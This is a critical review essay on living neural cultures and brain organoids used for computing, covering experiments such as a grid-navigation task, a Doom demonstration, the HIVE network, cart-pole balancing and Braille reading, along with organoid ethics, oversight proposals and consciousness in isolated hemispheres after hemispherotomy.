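|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39.3% | 52.8% | +3.3 points |
| Best 10% | 35.5% | 42.0% | +1.6 points |
| Worst 1% | 21.4% | 15.9% | −1.2 points |
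| Best 1%, output regions relabelled | 32.1% | 29.4% | −0.7 points |
| No cells | 6.6% | 9.3% | +0.5 points |

Agreement in the best trials rose, mostly in the last game. Chips that held only the culture fluid stayed near 10 per cent, so the electronics can't solve the task alone. Oddly, that is much worse than guessing. An agent that keeps repeating one action, such as pushing against a wall, could score that low. If that is what happened, the empty chips are a poor guide to how well an untrained culture would do.

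### The permuted control could not have failed

The fourth row of the table shows the permuted control, for which Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best trials and changed which region stood for which action. Activity in the "left" region might now count as "forward", for example. Agreement fell to about chance and the upward trend disappeared, which they take as evidence that performance depends on the correct mapping between regions and actions.

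But the result follows from arithmetic. There are six ways to assign three actions to three regions. On any given move one region wins, and that region stands for the correct action in exactly two of the six assignments. Agreement across all six must therefore add up to 2. If the true assignment has agreement *a*, the average over the other five is

(2 − *a*) / 5

Substituting the true-assignment values of 0.393 and 0.528 gives 0.321 and 0.294, which match the table. Whenever agreement rises under the true assignment, the permuted average must fall, whether the rise came from learning or luck.

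In one permutation, the team swapped only "left" and "right", and agreement in the best trials still rose by 2.2 points per game, about two-thirds of the original trend. So the cultures were mainly getting better at choosing when to go forward, as Zhou and colleagues also observe, rather than at turning the correct way.

The reward rule may explain why. Apart from food and collisions, the reward depended on whether the odour had become stronger. If the odour's strength depends only on distance, as the team's formula implies, turning on the spot wouldn't change it. The reward would be zero, and the culture would get random pulses even after turning the right way. Only forward moves could bring the regular feedback, so it would make sense for the cultures to learn about those first.

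### Learning or lucky drift

The larger worry is that selecting trials by score could produce these trends without any learning. The best 1 per cent of 256 trials is only two or three trials, each on up to five cultures. Neural cultures change spontaneously, and some changes improve performance on the task while others worsen it. Ranking the trials afterwards would put those that improved by chance at the top, with a rising trend, and those that worsened by chance at the bottom, with a falling trend, which is the pattern in the table. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline in the worst trials as real adaptation in an unhelpful direction, but spontaneous drift would explain it at least as well.

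Luck on individual moves would mostly average out over a trial, but slow drift in a culture's firing wouldn't, because a single change affects every move that follows. Significance tests that compare the best trials with the worst, or with empty chips, don't rule out drift, since ranking trials by performance when firing drifts would produce those differences too.

Zhou and colleagues report that the settings worked again in different cultures in different sessions, which is hard to explain if the first successes were flukes. The 12 winning settings also have the same minimum pulse rate, current and number of time steps per move, and they include every combination of three maximum rates, two pulse lengths and two speeds. Settings that won by chance would probably be more scattered, although the team may have chosen these 12 as a block rather than one by one.

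Two further experiments would do more to settle the question. One would run the 12 settings on new cultures and report every trial. The other would give live cultures feedback from another culture's game, a control that DishBrain also lacked. Replayed spontaneous activity can't replace this control, because a recording doesn't respond to anything. Learning seems to me the likelier explanation for at least part of the rise, because DishBrain's cultures improved with the usual feedback and not without it. But the effect is probably smaller than the best trials suggest.

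### A task that fits in a small table

The input has three possible values and there are three possible actions, so a table with nine entries could record how well each action works for each smell, which is all an agent needs to know. In 150 moves, a program filling in the table by trial and error could test each entry about 16 times. The ideal policy has only three rules: turn left on −1, go forward on 0, and turn right on +1. Zhou and colleagues left out tabular methods as too simple to capture the dynamics of learning. A table would still have been the most useful comparison, because it would have shown how little learning the task requires.

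The deep Q-network is a strange choice for so small a problem, and the rules of the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Such programs normally store their experiences and learn from each one many times, but this one could use each experience only once and had no more moves than the cultures. The team did try to make it competitive by testing about 9,500 configurations. The network needed at least four times as many games to match the cultures, and with up to 1,000 games it levelled off at around 75 per cent of the maximum score.

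The cultures therefore learned more from a small number of moves than one kind of program did, but they weren't faster or cheaper. With the best settings, a move and its feedback took 6 or 12 seconds, so 150 moves took at least 15 minutes. The program was an artificial neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, and an ordinary computer can run hundreds of moves with a network that size in seconds.

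### Why the team avoids the word "memory"

The cultures did better in five short games with rests than in one long game with the same number of moves, and their gains appeared only from the third game onwards. Although this pattern resembles memory of the earlier games, Zhou and colleagues avoid calling it that, partly because their framework doesn't yet define memory.

The rest between trials was two minutes, the same as the rest between games, so the previous trial's settings might still have been affecting the culture when a new trial began. The team mixed up the order of the settings to prevent a systematic bias, but that doesn't remove any carry-over. A late improvement could come from something the culture retained from games one and two, or from the slow fading of an earlier disturbance.

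The food also appeared in the same sequence of places in every game. A culture that developed a general habit, such as moving forward more often, might have benefited because the habit suited that layout. Changing the layout between games and retesting the cultures after hours or days would make a claim of memory much stronger.

### Who learned to play Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 culture playing Doom, "although not very well", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The neurons came largely from cells of Hon Weng Chong, the company's chief executive. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had built the system at a hackathon the company held with Stanford University.

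Doom is far harder than the grid task, but the experiment is weaker evidence of learning in the cells, because the software around them was learning too. According to *PPO training*, a page of DOOM Neuron's documentation, a standard learning algorithm trains both the encoder, which turns the game into pulses, and the decoder, which turns spikes into moves. Another page, *Encoder decoder*, quotes a code comment that recommends leaving the encoder's training on. The encoder, the culture and the decoder could all change, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved.

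In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026), Cole warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts choosing the actions itself. For the video, he used a simpler decoder whose output was a weighted sum of the spikes. His notes in the code repository, SeanCole02's *doom-neuron*, also describe tests in which random spikes, or no spikes, replaced the culture's activity. The system learned nothing in these tests, so Cole concludes that the CL1 was doing the learning.

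That conclusion goes too far. The system would fail both tests even if the neurons had been an unchanging relay, because with no spikes a weighted sum is zero for every action, and random spikes contain no information about the game. For example, if a culture always responded to one pattern of pulses by firing on the left and to another by firing on the right, the encoder could learn to play Doom and use those two responses to send its decisions to the decoder. Removing the culture would stop the messages even though the culture had never learned anything.

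Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed something. But a living network might well transform the signals usefully without learning. The test for learning would be to freeze the encoder and decoder and see whether the score keeps rising. Whether the cells learn is also a question for the robot dog that Nield (2026) describes in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, which uses Cortical Labs' neurons.

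### Twenty units in Singapore, fifteen in a network

Cortical Labs is also installing the machines in racks. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that a rack of 20 CL1s began running at the National University of Singapore's medical school in August 2026, and that a site in Melbourne has 120. The Singapore rack holds around four million neurons in 20 separate cultures of about 200,000 each. Supporters hope that such racks will do some of AI's work with much less electricity, but there is no published benchmark for the energy claim. The rack would draw about 450 watts, based on the median unit's power use, and nobody has shown what useful computation it can do.

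The company's most striking recent claim concerns HIVE, a network of 15 CL1s that it presented at a conference in Washington on 26 and 27 October 2026. Cortical Labs does not appear to have published a technical report on it, so the results are known only from news coverage. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) describes them as the company's own preliminary figures. In a symbol-recognition test, linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80 to 99 per cent. In a test that involved guiding a character across a grid, the scores, as a share of the maximum, were:

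| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | About 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves together | About 70% |
| Groups of CL1s with different parts of the task | About 80% |

Voting alone could account for the symbol result, without the cultures exchanging any information. If seven cultures are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time when there are two symbols to choose from. With ten symbols, the most common answer will be right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the wrong votes are spread across nine symbols and no single one is likely to outnumber the right answer.

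Reports differ over how the cultures came to specialise. According to Andrés, the creators say nobody programmed the division of labour. But WATTBA and *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) both attribute the 80 per cent score to a version in which the researchers divided the task among groups. Both accounts could be true if the cultures specialised further within those groups, but without a description of the method, it's impossible to tell how much of the organisation came from the cells.

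The grid test also does not show that HIVE "outsmarted AI", as some headlines claimed. The task looks very similar to the one in the navigation study, and the best single CL1 beat the deep Q-network by the same factor of 1.25. If the task and scoring are the same, a deep Q-network with enough practice reaches about 75 per cent, better than the cultures' joint decisions and a little worse than the specialised groups.

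A culture that performs well one day may do worse the next, and WATTBA reports Brett Kagan's view that useful systems therefore can't depend on one culture working perfectly every time. HIVE addresses this problem by pooling the output of several cultures, which makes the system less dependent on any one of them. Whether linked cultures could ever form a single mind depends on the kind of connection between them, not on their joint score.

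### Adaptation, agency and experience

The navigation study is better evidence of adaptive behaviour than the Doom video because its software stayed fixed, but it doesn't yet establish goal-directed agency. A culture that fires more in the "forward" region when it receives 32 pulses a second will often reach the food, but it may have no representation of food or of moving anywhere.

A live version of the permuted control would be a fairer test of agency. Researchers could train a culture, swap the output regions in the middle of a game, and see whether it takes less time than an untrained culture to learn the new way to reach the food. Quick recovery would suggest that the culture had learned something about the task, not only a fixed response to each pulse rate.

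The scores are not evidence about whether the cultures are conscious or can suffer, since a device with nine stored numbers could do well on the grid. The training method is more relevant to suffering. Milford, Shaw and Starke worried that unpredictable stimulation might feel bad to a culture that could feel anything. Under the apparent reward rule, the navigation cultures received this stimulation even after correct turns. Rewarding those turns would reduce random stimulation and would probably also help the cultures learn to steer.

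## Brain organoids: activity, learning and proposed safeguards

A brain organoid is a ball of neural tissue, usually no bigger than a peppercorn, that grows from stem cells and goes through some of the same steps as a fetal brain. It has more of a brain's organisation than the neurons in a CL1, which lie flat and connect more or less at random. If a mind needs organisation as well as living neurons, organoids are stronger candidates than flat cultures.

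### How organoids grow, and why they stay small

Researchers make human organoids from the same kind of reprogrammed cells used for flat cultures, but let the cells clump together. The clump first forms structures like the neural tube, the embryo's earliest nervous system, and its stem cells then produce neurons that arrange themselves. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the Asilomar Conference held in California in November 2025, describes this process. Some laboratories let the tissue develop unguided, which produces a mixture of brain regions. Others add growth factors at set stages to steer it towards one region, such as the cortex. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids*, a 2024 review, lists five main cell types in guided cortical organoids: excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons, glia and two kinds of progenitor,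 the cells that produce neurons.

Organised activity takes weeks to appear. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks…* (2025), followed human organoids for 14 weeks. They saw no bursts at two weeks, frequent but poorly coordinated bursts at four to six, and slower, more synchronised ones at eight. After week ten, fewer organoids were active during the six-minute recordings. The team suggests that maturing astrocytes, a type of glia, were damping the network's activity.

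Individual cells continue to mature for much longer. Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has kept organoids alive for seven years, and Zimmer (2025) reports in the New York Times that the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child of about the same age. The finding doesn't cover their circuits. A child's circuits develop with constant input from eyes, ears and limbs, and Arlotta's organoids grew without any. Her team is now adding light-sensitive cells to see whether stimulation makes the tissue more complex.

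Organoids stay small because they have no blood supply. Oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside and reach only a few millimetres deep. The largest organoids have one or two million neurons, roughly as many as a honeybee. Some researchers are trying to grow blood vessels in the tissue, and others transplant it into animals, whose own vessels can supply it. *Beyond consciousness*, a review of the ethics of this research by Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, describes an experiment in which activating transplanted human tissue with light changed how rats sought rewards. The rat supplied the body, the senses and most of the brain, though.

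The other way around the size limit is to join organoids together. An assembloid is a set of organoids, usually two to four, that represent different regions and grow connections to each other. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford built one from sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. When the researchers exposed the sensory part to the chemical that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the chain, and the four parts also fired in synchrony. A mutation that makes people unusually sensitive to pain strengthened the synchrony. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes a different method, which keeps the organoids apart and lets bundles of axons grow between them, so researchers can choose the layout, such as a loop.

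### The comparison with premature infants

The best-known evidence of brain-like activity in organoids dates from 2019. Alysson Muotri's group at the University of California, San Diego, recorded the activity of cortical organoids for about ten months and compared it with electroencephalograms (EEGs), or scalp recordings of brain activity, from premature infants. The group trained a program to estimate an infant's age from EEG features such as how often bursts of activity occurred. When the group applied the program to the organoid recordings, its estimates rose with the organoids' real age.

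This suggests that some features of early brain activity can develop on a similar timetable without a body. It is much weaker evidence that an organoid's activity is like an infant's. An EEG blends signals from large areas of cortex, while electrodes under an organoid pick up a small patch of tissue. The comparison also used summary features, and the activity of a very premature brain is fairly simple, with bursts separated by silence, a pattern that flat cultures also produce.

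Alam El Din and colleagues later mentioned the result in one sentence, as a sign that organoids reproduce some brain function. *‘Consciousnessoids’*, a 2021 paper on using organoids to study consciousness, argues that matching such a benchmark wouldn't confirm consciousness in tissue that doesn't interact with an environment. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) counts Muotri himself among the few experts who believe that organoids may already be conscious in "their own way". The EEG comparison can't support that claim, because it is uncertain whether the youngest premature infants are conscious.

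### Mouse organoids and a falling pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues tested whether an organoid grown from mouse stem cells could learn to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, much as a person balances a ruler on one hand. They released the study in December 2024, and *Cell Reports* has since published it.

The researchers chose two neurons in each organoid for input and two for output, preferring pairs in which stimulating one neuron reliably made the other fire. The rate of pulses to the input neurons conveyed the pole's angle, and the spikes of the output neurons determined how hard the cart was pushed left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

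The organoid received no feedback while the pole was up. After a fall, software delivered a short burst of pulses to other neurons in the organoid if the pole had stayed up for less time on average over the last five attempts than over the last 20. In the "random" condition, it stimulated five neurons in a random order. In the "adaptive" condition, it stimulated a pair, and a reinforcement learning program favoured pairs that had been followed by an improvement when used before. Each training cycle lasted 15 minutes, usually followed by 45 minutes of rest.

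A cycle counted as proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted more than about 20 seconds, a standard that the team based on the top 1 per cent of scores from a program making random moves. The 2024 version gives these results, from 16 organoids:

| Training after falls | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
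| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), gives success rates of 46 per cent for adaptive training and 4.5 per cent for random training. These figures nearly match the last and second rows, so they probably compare cycles from different kinds of experiment. In experiments that alternated the conditions, which allow a fairer comparison, adaptive training succeeded about five times as often as random training, rather than the ten times the announcement's figures imply. That comparison is still imperfect because the two conditions stimulated different numbers of neurons. The significance tests also treat each cycle as a separate data point, although many cycles came from the same organoid.

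The cart-balancing experiment is still better evidence of change in living tissue than the Doom demonstration, in which software could learn to make the moves itself. In the cart experiment, the program that learned chose the pulses but had no control over the cart. It could affect the next attempt only by changing the organoid's state, so when its choice of pulses improved the balancing, the tissue must have changed.

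Robbins and colleagues call the result goal-directed learning, but the goal was in the software rather than the organoid. The software tracked the score, triggered training when it was necessary and recorded which pulses had helped. Keith Hengen, a biologist who took no part in the study, told UC Santa Cruz that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The experiment supports that claim if it means that outside signals can tune cortical tissue to do a job.

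After 45 minutes of rest, performance was back at its starting level. This makes the last two rows of the table puzzling. If an organoid keeps nothing from earlier cycles, an adaptive cycle should go equally well whatever came before it, yet success was twice as common when every cycle was adaptive. The organoids in those experiments may simply have been better. Or the program may have stored which pairs of neurons worked and used that information in later cycles, even though the tissue had lost what it learned. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, expects long-term learning to require organoids with several brain regions.

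### Looking for the ingredients of memory

Alam El Din and colleagues investigated whether human organoids have the machinery that brains use to store memories, without giving the organoids a task. Part of that machinery is a group of genes that switch on soon after strong activity and help make changes in synapses last. A drug that increases neural firing raised the activity of two of these genes in organoids aged eight and 13 weeks. Blocking one type of receptor important for plasticity stopped the network's bursts.

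The team then tried to change the connections directly. Each of ten wells held several organoids, and the team stimulated one neuron per well with theta bursts, a pattern neuroscientists often use to strengthen synapses. Seven wells responded with a surge of activity. The other three, which had been quiet beforehand, did not. Between one and three hours later, the team found no consistent change in the networks as a whole, but of 737 neurons across the seven wells, 16 fired more and 35 fired less.

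That is about 7 per cent. In a recording without stimulation, one of 40 neurons changed, and the team takes this 2.5 per cent as the level of random drift. But 40 neurons are too few to establish that level. Even if 7 per cent of unstimulated neurons drifted, a sample of 40 would include at most one such neuron over a fifth of the time. The evidence for the short-term response is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the lasting one. The phrase "building blocks" in the study's title is fair, because the experiment found parts of the machinery for memory but did not test whether an organoid could remember anything.

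### A Braille reader with an organoid in the middle

Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, used human organoids half a millimetre wide that belong to FinalSpark, a company that lets researchers run experiments on its tissue over the internet. A robot arm at the University of Bristol slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters 50 times. Software divided the sensor's output into eight regions and converted each region's signal into pulses for one of the organoid's eight electrodes. The software then counted the spikes at each electrode, and a conventional machine-learning program predicted the letter from the eight counts.

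The guesses were right 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent with three, compared with about 4 per cent by chance. News coverage in October 2026 went further, as in McRae's (2026) *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. The organoids received no feedback and had nothing to learn. Only the program that interpreted the spikes learned the alphabet. For the method to work, an organoid only has to respond differently to different pulses, and consistently enough for the program to tell the responses apart.

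The gain from adding organoids doesn't imply that they cooperate, either. Three organoids give the program 24 spike counts instead of eight, and noise in one is unlikely to match noise in the others. To find out what the tissue contributes, researchers should compare these results with those of the same program reading the touch signals directly. If the program did equally well without the organoids, they would only be relaying the signals. The same question applies to Brainoware, an earlier system from Feng Guo's group at Indiana University, in which a computer learned to identify spoken vowels from an organoid's responses.

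### Experts on intelligence, brains and pain

Pașca objects to companies advertising organoid intelligence. "Attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous," he told Zimmer. The experiments support him if intelligence means choosing one's own actions for a purpose, because software set the purpose in each case. But adaptive tissue would count as intelligent under some of the broad definitions that the DishBrain team relied on, so part of this dispute is again about how to define the word.

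Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who organised the Asilomar meeting with Pașca, denies that organoids are brains. He says in Undark that they are too small and, more importantly, that "they don't have the right architecture". He compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would call a skyscraper. Greely doesn't extend this argument to every future organoid. He says an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids might be about the size of a mouse brain, and he is confident that mice feel pain. If each organoid had two million neurons, the assembloid would have 40 million, more than half as many as a mouse has. Size alone wouldn't give it a mouse's abilities, but choosing and connecting the regions would supply some of the missing architecture.

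The Asilomar Conference report gives several reasons to think that current organoids are not sentient. They have no sense organs, no means of acting and no internal environment to regulate. They also lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. That last reason applies better to single organoids than to Pașca's pain assembloid, which joins a thalamic organoid to a cortical one. A path from one to the other is much simpler than the dense two-way connections in a mammal's brain, but it shows how quickly such reasons can become outdated.

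Pașca and the bioethicist Alta Charo have a more specific reason to think the pain assembloid doesn't suffer. In people, detecting a harmful stimulus and minding it depend on partly different circuits. Charo explains in Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that the assembloid has the pathway that carries the signal but not the one that makes it unpleasant. This is a strong argument against human-like pain, but it is less decisive against unfamiliar kinds of experience. Kataoka and colleagues consider such experiences a particular possibility in assembloids, because researchers can combine brain regions in ways not found in any brain.

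Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who works with Guo, is more concerned about large arrays built for computing. Guo's group has made phone-sized devices that link about six organoids by wire, and hopes to house hundreds of clusters. Hyun thinks such arrays might develop brain features that nobody designed, and he doesn't know how anyone would recognise when consciousness had appeared. Judging this risk by the number of neurons may overstate it, since organoids that communicate through a few electrodes exchange far less information than neighbouring parts of a brain do. Linking them with bundles of living axons would be a bigger step towards a single system. The project may also fail for practical reasons. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, calls the search for a general-purpose organoid computer "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks.

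On suffering, Hyun says he would worry more about memory and continuity of experience. An assembloid that remembered painful signals might come to dread them. Memory can make suffering worse or longer, but pain hurts while it lasts even if it is later forgotten. So although tissue that loses its training within 45 minutes is reassuring by Hyun's standard, its forgetting would not show that it had felt nothing.

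### Birch's brainstem rule

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has tried to write a precautionary rule that people with different theories of consciousness could accept. He starts from the widely accepted view that a person whose whole brain has died, including the brainstem, is not sentient. The brainstem controls waking and sleeping and helps keep the body's needs in balance. Current organoids have no working brainstem, so Birch thinks it is appropriate to doubt that they are sentient. In 2023 he proposed that people should treat an organoid as a "sentience candidate" if it develops or connects to a functioning brainstem that registers and prioritises its needs, regulates its arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking.

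A sentience candidate is a system that might realistically be sentient. Birch considers two responses if a type of organoid qualifies. One is a moratorium or ban on that type. The other is closer to the rules for animal research, where an ethics committee would weigh the possible harm of each experiment against its benefits.

The rule's advantage is that a laboratory can check for a sleep-wake cycle, whereas nobody can check directly for experience. But it may miss some cases, because it identifies only one kind of organoid that deserves caution. Hyun's arrays could grow very large without any brainstem tissue, and the pain assembloid has none. A cautious policy would therefore need further triggers.

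Kataoka and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as treating an organoid as conscious when there is a reasonable basis for thinking so and when wrongly denying its consciousness would do more harm than wrongly assuming it. They point out that wrongly assuming consciousness can also do serious harm, because restrictions may delay treatments. Animal-research rules are hard to transfer to organoids. One rule requires scientists to reduce suffering as far as possible, but nobody has an established way to measure an organoid's welfare.

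### What the Asilomar meeting agreed

The Asilomar meeting took place from 10 to 12 November 2025, at the site where scientists had debated the safety of genetic engineering 50 years earlier. A few days before the meeting, 17 scientists, including Arlotta, called for worldwide oversight of organoid research. Greely told Prabhune (2025), in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, that there is a gap in oversight because one set of committees protects human subjects and another protects laboratory animals, but an organoid is neither. Professional guidelines for stem-cell research cover organoids, but the society that writes them has substantially revised them only three times in 18 years.

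Participants agreed on the need for continuing surveillance of the field, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. For surveillance, they discussed comparing organoids with simple animals that appear to be sentient, and watching for sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli or signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. They also discussed making an ethical review compulsory when organoids reach certain combinations of size, complexity and function.

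The meeting set no values for those triggers and chose no body to apply them, so for now the proposal can't stop or delay any experiment. Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want something to look at the field, but that there was no obvious consensus on what that should be or what "looking at" meant.

One panel agreed unanimously that organoids are not conscious. According to Prabhune, the panel relied on definitions of consciousness that involve creating and retaining memories. The conclusion may well be right, but memory is a poor test of consciousness and could mislead laboratories that adopted it. People with severe amnesia are plainly conscious even though they can't form lasting memories, and an ordinary computer stores information without any sign of experience.

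### Donor consent and the nearer problems

Every human organoid comes from a donor's cells, and the donor may not know how they were used. Many laboratories use existing stem-cell lines whose donors gave "broad consent", which covers future research not yet planned at the time. Broad consent is harder to rely on for organoids because they can live for years and their uses keep changing. A donor who agreed to help research into a disease might object to a company using the same cells in a computer, or to researchers putting an organoid grown from them in a rat's brain. This problem mostly didn't arise with the Doom culture, because its main donor was Cortical Labs' chief executive.

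Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argued at Asilomar for ongoing governance instead of a single blanket consent form. Advisory panels that include patients' families could judge new uses as they arise. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends reviewing consent procedures so that donors know what may happen to their tissue. The council also wants a central log of organoid research and a public consultation on limits that scientists should not cross.

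These proposals don't depend on whether organoids have experiences. A donor can legitimately object to their cells being used in a commercial computer even if the tissue feels nothing. Haussler accepts that replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids, and says his team doesn't aim to do so.

Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that highly speculative talk of conscious organoids overshadows issues for which there is already evidence. They are concerned with what happens when AI models plan organoid experiments, analyse the data or control the stimulation, and when the results influence a patient's treatment. A mistake could then harm the patient, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt. Greely, in The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*,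 similarly puts donor consent and the welfare of animals that receive organoids ahead of pain in the organoids themselves.

That order of priority is sensible for today's tissue, but it doesn't justify ignoring sentience until it becomes urgent. Hyun helped write international guidelines on organoids about five years ago and recalls a "wait and see attitude", because nobody knew how fast the technology would move. He now says it reached a worrying stage rather quickly. Addressing the two concerns also requires much of the same information. A log of the source of the cells, the terms of the donor's consent, and the size and connections of each type of organoid would help protect donors now and let regulators see when someone was about to build Greely's 20-part assembloid.

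## A disconnected hemisphere: what theories of consciousness say about isolated tissue

An organoid has never had a body, senses or a working brainstem, so it is hard to tell which of these absences matters most. Hemispherotomy leaves patients with a far larger piece of human brain that had all three and then lost them. The operation treats severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged half of the brain and doesn't respond to drugs, and most of the patients are children.

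The surgeon cuts the fibres that connect the damaged hemisphere to the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to and from the cortex. This stops seizures from spreading. The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply, but it receives nothing from the eyes, ears or skin and can't control any muscles. Some patients keep a connection from the organ of smell, so the isolation may not be complete. The patient goes on talking and learning with the other hemisphere.

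### The argument for islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask whether the isolated hemisphere might still have experiences. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by the senses and can't be expressed through movement.

Their argument starts with people who have lost only part of their contact with the world. Someone who goes blind can still dream in pictures. People with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes, yet they are fully conscious. The anaesthetic ketamine can block both sensation and response while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, patients are completely paralysed, lose most sensation and can appear brain-dead, but some later remember having been conscious. If experience survives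 all these losses, it might also survive a complete and permanent loss of contact with the world.

People who have had one hemisphere removed can still be conscious, so a single hemisphere with its normal connections is also enough for consciousness. But these examples don't show that an isolated hemisphere could be conscious, because in all of them the cortex is still connected to the thalamus and brainstem. They are stronger evidence that a whole brain kept alive outside the body could be. In 2019 researchers restored some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death, but they saw no brain-wide activity, perhaps because their preserving fluid suppressed it.

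### Slow waves in ten children

The three researchers who wrote the islands paper later helped to test the idea. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined EEGs recorded from ten children before surgery and again between seven months and three years afterwards. Surgery had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings, and the team removed any stretches with epileptic activity.

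The team measured the strength of slow waves, those with fewer than two cycles a second, and the balance between slow and fast activity. For the balance, they fitted a straight line to the power *P* at each frequency *f*, with both on logarithmic scales:

log *P*(*f*) = *c* + *β* log *f*

The slope *β*, called the spectral exponent, is negative because fast activity is weaker than slow activity. It becomes more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. It stays closer to its waking value under ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but dreaming. The exponent therefore tracks consciousness better than responsiveness.

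After surgery, slow waves strengthened and the slope steepened in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly on the connected side. Compared with recordings of 44 healthy children awake and asleep, the slope on the connected side matched wakefulness, while the slope on the isolated side fell between the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, when dreams are less common. Activity on the damaged side was already somewhat slow before surgery, closer to light sleep than to full wakefulness, but the operation made a much larger difference.

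Both hemispheres had lost their connections to each other, but only one slowed down, so the likely cause is its loss of input from the thalamus and brainstem. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this, reporting that split-brain patients, whose hemispheres are separated from each other but not from these deeper structures, don't sleep with one hemisphere at a time.

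### What sleep-like activity can show

Slow waves matter because cortical neurons fall silent together during each one, which interrupts the back-and-forth signalling that many researchers think consciousness needs. But people in deep sleep aren't always unconscious. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people reported some experience in about 30 per cent of cases from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. Some who reported nothing may also have forgotten a dream.

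The isolated hemisphere seems less likely to have experiences than a sleeping person, though. Reports of dreams tend to go with large, steep slow waves that seem to reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, which can't reach the isolated cortex. Reports of no experience go with smaller, local waves. The children's waves look more like these smaller ones, but the recordings used only 19 electrodes, too few to be sure.

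The isolated cortex's activity also differed from that of ordinary sleep. It had no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces, and its waves were smaller and longer. "You can't really say it's 'sleep,'" Seth says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*. Slow waves don't rule out consciousness, either. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and plainly conscious.

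Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, which seems about right. But their analysis covered an average of seven minutes per recording, so it could have missed a hemisphere that occasionally became more active. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area that is active beneath the slow waves.

Brain scans offer only weak evidence that an isolated hemisphere is aware. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and found eight isolated hemispheres with little enough damage to analyse. In these, activity still rose and fell together across regions of the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream or remember. Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can also persist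 under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so its presence fits well with the slow waves. The isolated hemispheres had also partly lost the normal opposition between this network and other regions, which the team takes as a sign that any consciousness would be at a reduced level.

### Workspace, feedback and self-monitoring

Whether the hemisphere could be conscious also depends on what consciousness is, which researchers disagree about. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) cites a review that counted 22 theories based on neurobiology. Three of the best-known families of theories link consciousness to a particular way of processing information.

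According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously, such as those for vision, memory and planning. Information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections makes it available to all of them at once. This requires a sudden, self-sustaining surge of activity across frontal and parietal areas. A whole isolated hemisphere still has both areas and could in principle broadcast a memory or a dream image, but slow waves repeatedly silence its neurons, which would probably break up the surge.

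In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) applied several theories to DishBrain, which was a flat culture rather than an organoid. They conclude that it fails the workspace test because it has no long-term memory or system for assigning value. I think they're right, and that the problem is more fundamental than these missing parts. Cultures often produce bursts that spread across the whole network, but a burst counts as a broadcast only if it carries particular information to systems that can use it in different ways.

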